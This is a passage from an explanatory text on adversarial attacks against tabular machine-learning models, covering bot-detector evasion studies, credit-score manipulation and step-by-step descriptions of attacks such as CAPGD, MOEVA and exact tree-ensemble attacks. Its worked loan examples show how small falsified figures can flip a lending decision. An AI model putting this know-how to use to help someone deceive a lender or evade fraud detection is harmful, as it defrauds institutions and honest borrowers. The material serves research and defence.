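For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues built a website with two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD, and bought visits from 20 sellers who promised realistic traffic. They gave each seller a different secret address so they could be confident that every recorded request came from a bot. Between September and November 2023, they logged 507,080 requests. DataDome missed 44.6% of them and BotD missed 52.9% (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures). Both companies advertise an accuracy of at least 99%.

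The bots sent plainly false information about their devices and locations. Requests labelled as coming from iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. A single browser, identified by its cookie, reported several kinds of processor. One seller offered European visitors, and 99.8% of the IP addresses matched that claim, but only 56% of the browsers' time zones did.

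Many of the bots' records evaded detection despite violating domain constraints in these ways, although laboratory tests usually assume that such records fail. Nine of the ten screen resolutions most likely to get a supposed iPhone past DataDome don't exist on any iPhone. A test that discards every invalid record would have missed some of the attacks that worked on this site.

A request that reported any of five common PDF plugins almost always got past BotD. Reporting few processor cores seems to have helped requests get past DataDome. Among requests from three sellers with high evasion rates, 84.7% reported fewer than eight cores, compared with 38.2% from three sellers with low rates. This is only a correlation, and the sellers may have differed in other ways.

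Neither company discloses how its detector works, but both collect a set of attributes for each request, effectively a row in a table. Venugopalan and colleagues trained tree ensembles on these rows to predict each detector's decisions. On requests held back from training, the predictions were correct 97.7% of the time for BotD and 81.7% for DataDome. BotD therefore behaves almost exactly like a tabular model, while DataDome probably uses something more. Neither detector uses the same kind of tabular data as the TwitterBot or CTU-13 models.

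The evasion rates apply only to bots sold as undetectable, and they are three years old. Since then, both detectors have had time to improve, and AI agents that browse on a person's behalf have made it harder to classify traffic as human or bot.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The Kenyan fraudster needed only SIM cards and time, and many bots needed only a false plugin. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta argue from cases like these that actual attackers use simple tactics rather than the gradients used in many laboratory attacks. The gradient gives the change in a model's score for a tiny change in each input, and computing it requires white-box access or a good imitation of the model.

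A real attacker also faces a larger system in which the model is one component, often alongside parts that don't use machine learning. Apruzzese illustrates this in his conference slides with Facebook's spam detection. Dana's lender might likewise phone her employer, and if the call exposes the attack, changing the score from 0.60 to 0.49 accomplishes nothing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients, the systems aren't built to answer their queries, and the data columns are too tightly linked to change freely. The practical attack is a change made without any knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions even the published "real-world" attacks. It reviews cases drawn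 mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Academics staged some of them without malice, and others wouldn't have given a real attacker anything useful.

The objection seems right about how most attackers work, so a white-box success rate of 70% in the laboratory shouldn't be taken to predict that 70% of would-be defaulters will get through. Researchers should probably also spend more effort on crude attacks, including large changes to one or two columns, such as a bot reporting its device as an iPhone.

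But attackers can evade detection without using gradients. Nearly half of the purchased requests got past DataDome, and more than half got past BotD. The argument about network detectors also doesn't transfer neatly to credit, because a lender has to give every applicant an answer, which attackers were able to exploit with thirty SIM cards.

The lack of known gradient attacks also doesn't prove that none have occurred, because a lender that discovers a false income figure doesn't learn whether the applicant guessed it, copied it from a forum or computed it. A gradient search can still be useful to the defender even if no attacker would run one, because it may reveal an easily made record that evades the model. Somebody else could find that record by trial and error, and others could then copy it without understanding why it works.

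### Who pays

The first loss usually falls on whoever relied on the wrong decision, which in the Kenyan fraud was the lender. In the scheme behind the bots in *FP-Inconsistent*, a website's publisher buys fake visits, and advertisers pay for views that no person saw. The publisher may install an anti-bot service to reassure the advertisers, in which case it profits when the service fails to detect the bots.

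A lender can pass some of its losses on to other borrowers. Suppose it makes 100 loans of $10,000, and one borrower who evaded the model defaults and costs it $6,000. To recover the money from the other 99, it would have to charge each about $61 more. Niewzwaag and colleagues warn that manipulation disadvantages honest borrowers, but none of these studies measured how much of the loss they bear.

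Defences can also hurt honest people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) defines the social burden of a decision rule as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. A stricter threshold keeps out more unqualified people who game the rule, but raises this burden. In the earlier school example, a qualified family with 105 books has to spend 1.5 on another 15, which is still less than the 2 that admission is worth.

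Suppose books cost another family twice as much, perhaps because the nearest shop is far away. The same 15 books cost 3, so this family gives up, and the school rejects a child it wanted. Milli and colleagues show that this can burden a disadvantaged group more heavily. Differences of this size are realistic, since Björkegren and colleagues found a twofold gap in gaming ability among people in one city. Participants with advanced technical skills had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the gap came from something the researchers didn't observe.

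Honest website visitors suffer when a detector mistakes them for bots. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote filter rules based on the bots' inconsistencies, which reduced the requests that evaded DataDome by 48% and those that evaded BotD by 45%. They then tested the rules on 2,206 requests from students at their university. The rules wrongly flagged 3.2% of these, or about 70, probably because some students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. At the same rate, a site with a million human requests a day would flag about 32,000 of them. A CAPTCHA would let most of those people through, but it would take some time and irritate them.

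### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must also resist unauthorised third parties' attempts to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. The system's provider is responsible for meeting these requirements, and a lender that builds its own model is the provider.

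Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or require a specific test. It is unclear whether an applicant who overstates her own income counts as an unauthorised third party. The high-risk category for credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and ordinary bot detection on websites isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check the amended timetable.

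The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, which can make those decisions easier to game. The Kenyan results probably overstate this problem for a bank, because participants saw every coefficient and a general explanation would reveal less. Even with full disclosure, Björkegren and colleagues found that switching to robust rules removed 59% of the performance loss from disclosure, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

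## Why can small changes flip a tree-based model?

Each test in a tree ensemble compares one column with a threshold, and together the thresholds divide all possible records into boxes. Every record in a box gets the same score, but the score can jump when a small change moves a record across a threshold.

### An example with three trees

Suppose Dana's lender replaces its scorecard with a random forest of three trees, each with a single split. The trees test her income, her debt ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) and her credit utilisation (the share of her card limit she is using). She earns $42,000 a year, pays $1,270 a month on her debts and owes $3,040 on a card with a $10,000 limit. As before, the lender rejects any application that scores above 0.5.

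| Tree | Threshold | Dana's value | Leaf value | Changed value | New leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $42,500 | $42,000 | 0.66 | $42,600 | 0.45 |
| Debt ratio | 36% | 36.3% | 0.62 | 35.8% | 0.46 |
| Credit utilisation | 30% | 30.4% | 0.64 | 29.9% | 0.40 |
| **Score (average)** | | | **0.64** | | **0.44** |

Dana first adds $600, or 1.4%, to her stated income. This also lowers her debt ratio, so two trees change their output and the score drops from 0.64 to 0.52. Then she pays $50 off her card. The score drops to 0.44 and the lender approves the loan. On the logistic scorecard from the first section, the extra $600 would have lowered her score by less than 0.01.

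If Dana earned $35,000, she could claim $7,000 more without any effect. Her claimed income would still be below $42,500, and her debt ratio would fall from 43.5% to 36.3%, which is still too high. How easily she can flip the decision depends on how close her record is to the thresholds, and a score of 0.64 doesn't show how close it is.

### Why thresholds end up close to the data

Training builds a tree one split at a time. In the simplest version, the algorithm sorts the rows by a column, tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values, and calculates how well each one separates the rows. It does this for every column and keeps the best split. XGBoost scores a split by

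*S* = ½ [ *G*₁² / (*H*₁ + *λ*) + *G*₂² / (*H*₂ + *λ*) − (*G*₁ + *G*₂)² / (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + *λ*) ] − *γ*.

Here 1 and 2 stand for the rows on either side of the threshold. For a model that predicts default, *G* is the sum of the current errors (predicted probability minus actual outcome), *H* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the predicted probabilities *p*, and *λ* and *γ* penalise complicated trees. A column's values affect the score only by determining which side each row is on, so a threshold $5 away from thousands of applicants scores exactly as well as one $5,000 away if both divide the rows the same way.

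Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give an example with ten data points and two features. Ordinary training chooses the most accurate split, which classifies eight points correctly. But all ten lie close to that split, so an attacker who can move each point slightly can make it misclassify all of them. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right however the attacker moves the points within the same limit.

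In a large loan book, some thresholds are bound to be close to somebody. With a million loans, neighbouring incomes may be only a few dollars apart, so there is hardly any empty space in the busy part of the range. Images of handwritten digits do have such a space, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Ordinary training doesn't use it. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), ordinary boosted models put almost all their thresholds very close to 0 or 1, the two ends of the brightness scale. Models trained to resist attack put most of theirs between 0.3 and 0.7. (A later section covers how such training works and what it costs.)

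Chen and colleagues also measured how far an attacker has to move a record to fool an ordinary boosted model. They scaled every column from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change all of them. On three non-image datasets, the largest change to any column in the smallest successful attack averaged 0.047, 0.034 and 0.031. If incomes ran from zero to $200,000, a change of 0.03 would be $6,000. A loan officer might notice that, but it is a small change to reverse a decision. None of the three datasets concerned lending, and the models date from 2019.

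### Why averaging many trees doesn't help enough

Averaging cancels much of the accidental error because that error differs from tree to tree. But an attacker can look for a change that pushes most of the trees in the same direction.

Such changes exist because the trees learn from overlapping samples of the same loans. If the default rate drops noticeably at around $42,500, many trees will split near there. Suppose 120 of a forest's 200 trees have a threshold between $42,000 and $43,000, and crossing it lowers each one's output by 0.2. Each of these trees changes the forest's average by only 0.001, but raising an applicant's income from $42,000 to $43,000 changes all 120 at once and lowers the average by 0.12, for example from 0.60 to 0.48.

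*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) explains that trees can interact under attack only if they have thresholds close together on the same column. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), if different trees' thresholds on a column are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, the attacker can exploit that column in at most one tree. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this spacing, and a model with hundreds of trees and a few dozen columns is unlikely to have it by chance.

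Adding trees didn't consistently help in experiments either. Chen and colleagues found that larger boosted models were generally harder to fool on two image datasets, but became easier to fool on some other datasets as the number of trees grew. Making the trees shallower didn't solve the problem on handwritten digits.

### Glitches

When thresholds are close together, the score can also fall and then rise as a single column increases. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

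Formally, a glitch consists of three records *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ that differ in only one column, with *x* in the middle. The output at *x* must be either lower than at both of the others or higher than at both. The size of the glitch is

min( |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁻)|, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)| ) / |*x*⁺ − *x*⁻|,

which is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer records.

Two nearby thresholds are enough to create a narrow range of incomes that the model scores differently from those on either side. Suppose one tree lowers the estimated risk for incomes above $42,500, and another raises it by the same amount above $42,700, perhaps because a few borrowers in that range happened to default. An applicant who reports $42,600 then gets a better score than one who reports $42,400 or $42,800. A single tree that tests income twice could produce the same pattern, although Chandra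 and colleagues state that the two thresholds must belong to different trees.

One example is an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the estimated probability of cancer falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists agreed that this was an anomaly. However, the values in the other columns were also set by the search, and they include a standard error of −0.6, which no patient could have. The example shows a fault in the model, but that fault might not affect a real case.

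Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. A bankruptcy model with 200 trees had glitches in all 16 of its input columns, although the search counted even very small ones. The researchers conjecture that most glitches arise where training data is sparse, but they haven't tested this.

Most evasions don't need a glitch. Chandra and colleagues took an ordinary boosted model for a dataset with 22 columns and searched around 2,200 test records. Changes of at most 0.004, on columns scaled from 0 to 1, could flip the decision for 396 of the records, but the search found only 31 glitches. In 133 of the 396 cases, the training data contained close neighbours with different labels. A jump in the score is therefore not always a mistake, since any cut-off has to separate some nearly identical applicants.

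### Finding the smallest change exactly

Because the score is constant inside each box, an attacker who has the model needs to consider only finitely many boxes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use this to find the smallest change that flips a decision. They write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

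Each test of the form "column below threshold" gets a variable *p*, which is 1 if the new record passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Each leaf gets a variable *l*, which is 1 if the record ends up there and 0 otherwise. Four kinds of constraint make the variables behave like a real record in a real forest:

1. Tests on the same column must agree. An income below $42,500 is also below $50,000, so if the thresholds are in rising order, *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*ₖ.
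2. The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1, so the record reaches exactly one leaf.
3. The leaf must match the tests on the way to it. For each test, the variables of the leaves on its "yes" side add up to at most *p*, and those on its "no" side to at most 1 − *p*.
4. The decision must change. If *v* is the value of a leaf, the total of all the products *v* × *l* has to be on the other side of the cut-off.

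The program then minimises the distance from the original record. For each column, the best choice is to leave the value alone or move it just over the nearest edge of the new box, so the distance also depends only on the *p* variables. This distance can be the number of changed columns, the total change, the straight-line distance or the largest single change. The method can also give each column its own fixed penalty, which makes it similar to the cost-based attacks described earlier.

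For Dana's three trees, the variables for income, debt ratio and credit utilisation start at (1, 0, 0), since only her income is below its threshold. Two of the eight possible combinations get her approved: (0, 1, 1), with a score of 0.44, and (0, 0, 1), with 0.49. The second is impossible if she still pays $1,270 a month, because an income of $42,500 or more brings her debt ratio below 36%. Kantchelian and colleagues' method accepts domain constraints, so adding *p*(income) + *p*(debt ratio) ≥ 1 rules this combination out. The nearest record in the remaining box has an income of exactly $42,500, so Dana claimed $100 more than she needed to.

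Eight combinations are easy to check by hand, but the number of combinations can double with every additional test. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any record with a positive total score, no matter how far it is from the original, is NP-complete. They do this by translating a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. With *m* clauses, they build *m* trees. Each tree outputs 1 if the record satisfies its clause and −*m* if it doesn't. The total is positive only if the record satisfies every clause, so a fast method for attacking any tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

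This gives lenders little protection. The result concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues found the solving times acceptable for ordinary models. An attacker also doesn't need the smallest change, only one that is easy enough to make. The difficulty mainly affects defenders who want to prove that no attack exists. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the exact method ran out of time on a model with 100 trees and another with 300.

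Kantchelian and colleagues tried the attack on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted model had 1,000 trees and an error rate of 0.25%, and the random forest had 80 trees and an error rate of 0.20%. Starting from 100 images that every model classified correctly, they measured how much change each model could withstand. The two tree ensembles withstood the least change on all four measures of distance.

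The comparison was slightly unfair to the trees because Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the neural network and one other model with approximate methods, which may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled them. But the trees also did worse than the linear models, for which the attack was exact. A greater limitation is that the inputs were images with 784 pixels, all of which the attacker could change. Later sections compare trees with other models on credit and bot data.

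A recent test on network traffic had a very different result. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) ran the exact attack on a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost model with 300, both of which detect hostile traffic, including botnets. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 columns, such as packet sizes and timing, but not the victim's replies. With a budget large enough to roughly double a typical column's value, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the hostile records could not evade the random forest, compared with 100.0% for XGBoost. Even with a much larger budget, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%.

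Zaro found that the trees held up better than expected. One possible explanation, which Zaro didn't test, is that many splits use columns the attacker can't change. The models also separated hostile from normal traffic almost perfectly before any attack, so most records may have started far from the decision boundary. Credit models rarely separate their classes this well. Either way, nearby thresholds make a model vulnerable only if the attacker can cross enough of them to change the decision.

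### Attacks that only query the model

The exact attack is white-box, meaning it needs access to the model's internals. Black-box attacks don't need that access, but they require many queries. Dana could hardly submit 150 loan applications unnoticed, so she would probably have to query an imitation model and use the result against the real one.

HopSkipJump needs only the model's decision. It starts from a record the model approves, perhaps one with an income of $60,000 and little debt, and repeatedly halves the distance between that record and Dana's until it finds a point on the boundary between approval and rejection. It then tries small random steps from that point. The steps that lead to approval show roughly how the boundary is oriented, so the attack can move along it to a point closer to Dana's record and repeat.

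Square Attack, named for the square patches it changes in images, needs access to the model's output score. It makes random changes within the budget and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. Because the changes are sizeable, they can cross the trees' thresholds even if the attacker doesn't know where those thresholds are.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, also uses scores, but tries to reconstruct the gradient. For each column *j*, it takes a tiny step *δ* and computes

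*g*ⱼ = [*L*(*x* + *δe*ⱼ) − *L*(*x*)] / *δ*,

where *L* measures how wrong the model is and *e*ⱼ means that only column *j* changes. On a neural network, this usually gives a good estimate of the slope. On Dana's three trees, raising her income from $42,000 to $42,001 leaves the score at 0.64, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens with the other columns. ZOO detects no direction in which to move, even though the score drops sharply $500 away.

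Uninformative gradients don't make a tree-based model robust. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for a network intrusion detector, adds XGBoost and LightGBM partly because their gradients reveal so little. *Soft Learning* (2026) proves a theorem about the "partial adversarial immunity" of models with flat regions. The theorem assumes that the change is too small to take the record out of its box, the region where the score is constant, so no attack can change the score. It doesn't show how far a record is from the edge of its box, which is what matters to an attacker.

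Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading ZOO can be. They attacked random forests and XGBoost on four security datasets, one of phishing websites and three of network traffic. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per column. These are the results for XGBoost:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
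|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, testing the model only with ZOO would suggest that attacks have almost no effect, but under Square Attack it does worse than guessing. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset.

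ZOO didn't fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data, it used 980 queries per record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 didn't change XGBoost's index. On UNSW-NB15, ZOO got somewhat stronger when it estimated the slope for more columns, presumably because some of its steps crossed a threshold.

ZOO worked better against the random forests, whose index ranged from 0.654 to 0.915. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to smoother boundaries. A random forest's score is also constant inside boxes, but the forests had deeper trees than the XGBoost models on every dataset, so their boxes were probably smaller and a short step was more likely to leave one.

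The Square Attack results don't estimate what a real attacker would achieve, because the attack could change every column and ignore domain constraints, so some of the altered records couldn't exist. The results also include errors in both directions, so they count harmless traffic that the model wrongly flagged. Zaro's attacker, who could change only about half the columns, hardly ever evaded similar models. The two studies used different data and measured attack budgets differently, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. The comparison between ZOO and Square Attack is sounder because both attacked the same models under the same rules.

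## Why can small changes flip a neural network trained on tables?

A neural network's score, unlike a tree ensemble's, has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. One backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the slope for every column at once, so an attacker can change the values in all of them together.

### Many small moves add up

The effect is clearest in a linear score. Suppose Dana's lender scales five columns from 0 to 1 and combines them with the weights below. Her total *z* is 0.22, which gives a score of 0.55, so the lender rejects her. She then changes her value in every column by 0.05 in the direction that lowers *z*.

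| Column | Range scaled to 0–1 | Weight | Dana's change | Effect on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 to $100,000 | −1.5 | $5,000 more | −0.075 |
| Loan amount | $0 to $40,000 | +1.2 | $2,000 less | −0.060 |
| Credit utilisation | 0% to 100% | +1.0 | 5 points less | −0.050 |
| Years in current job | 0 to 20 | −0.8 | 1 year more | −0.040 |
| Monthly debt payments | $0 to $4,000 | +0.5 | $200 less | −0.025 |
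| **Total** | | | | **−0.250** |

Her new total is −0.03, which gives a score of 0.49, so the lender approves the loan. Changing income alone, which has the largest effect of the five, would have lowered *z* by only 0.075. Of the 32 ways to move each of the five columns up or down by 0.05, only this one gets her approved.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. If no column may move by more than *ε*, the most an attacker can change a linear total is

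*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of columns. For Dana, this is 0.05 × 1 × 5 = 0.25. With 100 columns and the same average weight it would be 5, enough to turn a score of 0.99 into 0.40. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, the calculated changes raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%.

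For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*J*),

where *J* measures how wrong the model is and ∇*J* is its slope in each column. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because networks are nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption, having found that networks bend more along the attack's direction than along random ones. The attack can still succeed, because the slope only has to point roughly the right way. An attacker can also take many short steps and recalculate the slope after each one.

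The direction of a change matters on tables too. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to imitate three models that detect hostile network traffic. They attacked the imitations, then tested the altered rows on the original models. In most settings, the calculated changes flipped more decisions than random noise of the same size. However, the attacker could change every column and ignore domain constraints, so some altered rows may not correspond to any possible traffic.

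### Why the standard image attack fails on tables

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack that takes many short steps. After each step, it checks the distance from the original record and pulls the new one back if it has gone over budget:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ + *α* × sign(∇*J*) ),

where *α* is the step size and Π is the pull back to the budget, called projection.

PGD soon turns a loan record into one that no applicant could submit. If the model stores "small business" as (1, 0) and "debt consolidation" as (0, 1), a step might leave the loan's purpose at (0.8, 0.2), which no application form allows. PGD might also cut the loan to $11,500 without updating the instalment, or lower the interest rate, which the lender sets. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitoring system that quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns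 a rejection.

Immutable columns are the easiest of these problems to fix, because the attacker can set their slopes to zero. Broken rules are harder to fix. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD on 4,000 Lending Club loans and 389 botnet records, using slopes only for the mutable columns. The attack fooled the neural network on 22% of the loans and all of the botnet records, but every successful record broke at least one rule.

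They then used a mathematical solver to find a valid record close to each of PGD's results. For the botnet data, the solver always found one, but the network classified all of these records correctly, so making the records follow the rules at the end had undone the attack.

The alternative is to take the rules into account during the search. CPGD, the constrained version of PGD from the same work, subtracts the rule penalties from the quantity it maximises. It produced valid records that fooled the model for 9.85% of the loans and none of the botnet traffic. In their stricter tests, Zeng and colleagues also correct the record after every step.

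### CAPGD, step by step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), suspected that CPGD failed partly because its steps shrank on a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack was making progress. Their replacement, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), works as follows:

1. **Start twice.** One run begins at the original record and the other at a random point within the budget, in case the first gets stuck among invalid records.
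2. **Measure progress.** The attack maximises the model's error minus the penalties for all broken rules. If a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, a term of 41 has a penalty of min(|41 − 36|, |41 − 60|) = 5.
3. **Move uphill.** Each move combines 75% of the newly calculated step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly.
4. **Project.** If the changes exceed the budget, the attack shrinks them in proportion. With a budget of 0.5, changes of 0.6 and 0.8 in two columns have a straight-line length of 1.0, so they become 0.3 and 0.4.
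5. **Repair.** The attack recalculates any column that a formula determines, and keeps every column within its permitted type and range.
6. **Adapt the step size.** The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps brought progress, or if the best result has stopped improving.

The loan instalment shows how repair works. The formula is

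*I* = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1),

where *L* is the loan amount, *r* is the monthly interest rate and *n* is the number of months. For Dana's loan, *r* = 0.14/12, or about 0.0117, and *n* = 36, which gives her instalment of $410.13.

Suppose a step lowers the amount to $11,500 and the instalment to $385. The formula gives $393.04 for a loan of that size, so the penalty is 8.04. The repair replaces the $385 with $393.04, which may undo some of the attack's progress if the model treats a higher instalment as riskier. But the next step starts from the repaired record and can make up for this by changing another column, such as income. This wasn't possible when the solver corrected PGD's results, because no attack steps followed the correction.

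Repair works only for rules that set one column equal to a formula. It can't enforce a rule like "open accounts must not exceed total accounts", so the attack relies on the penalty for such rules. Repair can also push a record over the budget, and the next projection then brings it back within the limit.

Simonetto and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives TabNet's robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

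| Version of CAPGD | Loans (LCLD) | Phishing links (URL) | Intensive-care patients (WiDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.3% | 19.3% | 10.2% |
| No repair | 30.4% | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| No adaptive step size | 7.3% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| No start from the original record | 33.1% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| No random start | 10.8% | 29.7% | 17.5% |

Repair matters only on the loan dataset, probably because it has formulas like the one for the instalment, while the other two datasets have mostly simple inequalities. The adaptive step size matters much more on those two.

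### MOEVA, a search without gradients

MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced alongside CPGD, is a genetic search. It needs the model's score and the domain constraints but no gradient, so it also works on random forests. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

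The search starts with many copies of the original record because it already satisfies every rule. In each generation, the search combines pairs of records by taking some columns from one parent and the rest from the other. It then makes random changes to the mutable columns and selects which records to keep.

Suppose one version of Dana's application has a score of 0.48, a distance of 0.30 and no penalty, and another has a score of 0.52, a distance of 0.34 and a penalty of 5. The search ranks the second version lower because it is worse on all three counts. A third version, with a score of 0.46, a distance of 0.38 and no penalty, ranks equally with the first because it has a better score but a larger change. Keeping both gives the search more varied versions to build the next generation from.

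MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the loans, compared with 9.85% for CPGD. It also succeeded on all of the botnet records, but it needed 1,000 generations to do so. After 100 generations, it had succeeded on only 13% of them.

### CAA, and how well it works

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA only on those that CAPGD failed to disguise.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on the five deep tabular models described in the first section, which date from 2018 to 2021, using the loan and botnet data, phishing links and intensive-care patient records. The attack could move each input a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. If every column runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 experiments, an attacker could move one column through half its range, or 25 columns through a tenth of theirs. That is a lot for a number such as income, but changing a loan's term from 36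 to 60 months would be a distance of 1, which is over the limit.

CAPGD was far stronger than earlier gradient attacks. Its biggest advantage was on phishing links, where it cut TabTransformer's robust accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 91.9% under CPGD. Across all the models and datasets, CAPGD disguised every record that either CPGD or LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, could disguise, plus 6,597 on which both failed.

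CPGD and CAPGD each had only ten steps per record in this comparison. More steps might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, since CPGD still failed on 90% of the loans with 1,000 steps in the 2021 experiment.

The results for TabNet show why CAA combines two methods:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under CAPGD | Under MOEVA | Under CAA | MOEVA's time | CAA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
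| Loans (LCLD) | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 s | 23 s |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |
| Phishing links (URL) | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 165 s | 58 s |
| Intensive-care patients (WiDS) | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |

Accuracy here covers only the class the attacker wants to escape. MOEVA disguised every botnet record that TabNet had detected, although TabNet would look almost perfectly robust on botnet traffic if it were tested only against CAPGD.

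CAPGD failed against all five botnet models. Of the 360 rules in that dataset, two each involve 90 columns and require one sum of columns to equal another. Repair can't enforce these because neither side is a single column. Another 34 rules limit the average packet size, and 324 require one statistic not to exceed another. Simonetto and colleagues found that dropping any single group didn't help CAPGD. The number of rules also mattered. With only the 324 rules applied, TabNet's robust accuracy was 95.3%, but it fell to 43.0% when they kept a random tenth of them.

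CAA was the strongest attack in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it tied with MOEVA in the five that involved botnet traffic. In two of those five, no attack worked. The paper's abstract reports 17 wins, which is correct if the other three ties count as wins. CAA lost only once, by 0.6 percentage points, to BF*, a search related to the one Kireev and colleagues use. Many of CAA's wins are unsurprising, because it includes both CAPGD and MOEVA and should rarely do worse than either.

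CAA's speed is a more useful result. It was up to five times as fast as MOEVA, because CAPGD had dealt with the easy records within seconds. On botnet traffic, where CAPGD achieved nothing, CAA took between 8% and 16% longer than MOEVA. BF* was much slower, taking 10,472 seconds on one combination that CAA finished in 25.

Giving CAPGD 100 steps instead of ten lowered robust accuracy by less than four points in every case. Giving MOEVA more generations sometimes had a much larger effect. The RLN botnet model kept 94.0% of its detections after 100 generations and none after 1,000. On the loan data, however, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose slightly with more generations, from 7.9% to 10.5%. The search seems to have found successful records and then replaced them with others. When the population was ten times as large, the attack's success rate kept rising with the number of generations.

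### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model relates a new row to its labelled context through attention, a calculation that compares the new row with the context rows and gives more weight to those it finds relevant. In a much simplified version, the probability of default is

*p*(*x*) = *a*₁(*x*)*y*₁ + *a*₂(*x*)*y*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*x*)*y*ₙ,

where *y* is 1 for a past loan that defaulted and 0 for one that was repaid. The weights *a* add up to 1 and depend on how similar each past loan is to the new application.

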